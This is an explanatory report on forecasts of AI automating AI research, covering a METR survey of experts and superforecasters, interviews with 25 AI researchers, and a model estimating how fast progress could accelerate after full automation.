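In a small survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027. METR published the results around the time of GPT-5's release in August 2025.

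The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better methods. To count as a threefold acceleration, effective compute had to grow by as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answers were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

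The superforecasters thought a rapid acceleration was more than twice as likely if AI systems succeeded at long projects, while the experts thought such success would make almost no difference to the chance. Both groups thought that even AI systems better than people at such projects would probably not triple the pace of progress by the deadline.

The experts answered very differently when asked to assume that a panel of specialists agreed AI could *replace* human researchers. They then considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So the experts saw a big difference between AI that completes research projects better than people and AI that makes people unnecessary. They may have thought that in the first case people would still slow the work, because they would choose the projects and judge the results.

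The deadline probably lowered all these numbers. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If AI reached parity in the middle of 2027, the first six months would bring half a year's progress at the old pace, and the remaining 18 months would have to bring five and a half years' worth, a speed-up of about 3.7x. If AI reached parity at the end of 2027, the speed-up would have to be 5x. Some forecasters could have expected progress to triple in speed after parity and still given a low probability.

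With so few participants, the medians could shift noticeably if one or two people changed their minds, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The participants' reasons are more useful than the medians. Both groups thought they would learn little from seeing AI succeed at day-long research tasks, because many already expected AI to master them by 2027. One participant said that such tests don't capture novelty and open-ended planning well. Both groups also thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up, and that if anything did, it would most likely be improvements to models after their initial training.

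### Where AI researchers disagree

Interviews help explain why people in the field expect such different things. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

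Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five.

The clearest split was between current staff of frontier companies, who mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements to existing systems, and academics, who more often thought it would take new concepts. The company researchers said they had watched arguments against further progress fail year after year, though some added that firm believers often leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics face pressures too. One interviewee said that anyone at a university who raises the possibility of an intelligence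 explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

Field and colleagues also heard that people with similar employers tend to think alike. So seven researchers at frontier companies who agree may provide little more evidence than two or three would, and the same is true of the academics.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out. Optimists and sceptics alike often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas but that telling good ones from bad would be difficult. A doctoral student argued that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them. The student added that AI models learn what is typical of their training data and miss the exceptions.

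One researcher at a frontier company expected a threshold, but not at the level of the best humans. In this researcher's view, research would no longer have to wait for people once a model could evaluate and rank its own answers well enough. A second company researcher rejected the idea of a threshold. He complained that others talk as if self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, when to him "it seems much more gradual".

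Of the 20 participants who clearly said what companies would do with AI that could advance AI research, half expected them to keep it for internal use. METR's findings at Anthropic partly support this, since the acceleration is much easier to see in models the company hasn't released. Outsiders who follow only public models may therefore not notice a change of pace until months after it begins.

The sample was far from random. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through the literature on recursive self-improvement, so people who find the subject silly are probably under-represented. The interviews also took place before any 2026 models came out, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

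### Ten times as fast within a year and a half?

Forecasters have become bolder about when AI will be able to do all of this research. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, point to tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think policymakers should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

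Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the trend in Anthropic's figures for the work that Claude leads. He projects that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. I put little weight on that date because the trend covers only six months, the ratings come from Anthropic's own models, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

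Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen after full automation. In their model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much faster progress gets with more research labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.

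The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent rate for improvements in training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After a little over a year, progress is about three times as fast as today, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, it is more than ten times as fast.

This calculation assumes that progress is still at today's pace when AI research becomes fully automated, even though Chan and colleagues also estimate that a single company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on up to a day's worth of research work. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. If even a small part of them could be useful at once, progress would speed up immediately and reach the tenfold pace sooner.

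Other simplifications make the calculation too optimistic. It leaves out limits on computing power and data, and some of the improvement attributed to researchers in the estimates of λ and β may have come from more chips. The estimates are also imprecise. The central values of r (λ/β) range from 1.2 to 1.9 in the three areas, but in two of them the 90% interval extends well below 1, and progress would slow down if r were below 1.

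Chan and colleagues mention one reason r might be higher. Their model treats a better AI system as equivalent to a proportionally larger number of researchers, but even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, better AI systems would add more to research than the model assumes. It would also mean that 20 million AI researchers of ordinary ability would be worth much less than their number suggests, so more of the acceleration would come only after AI systems became exceptional.
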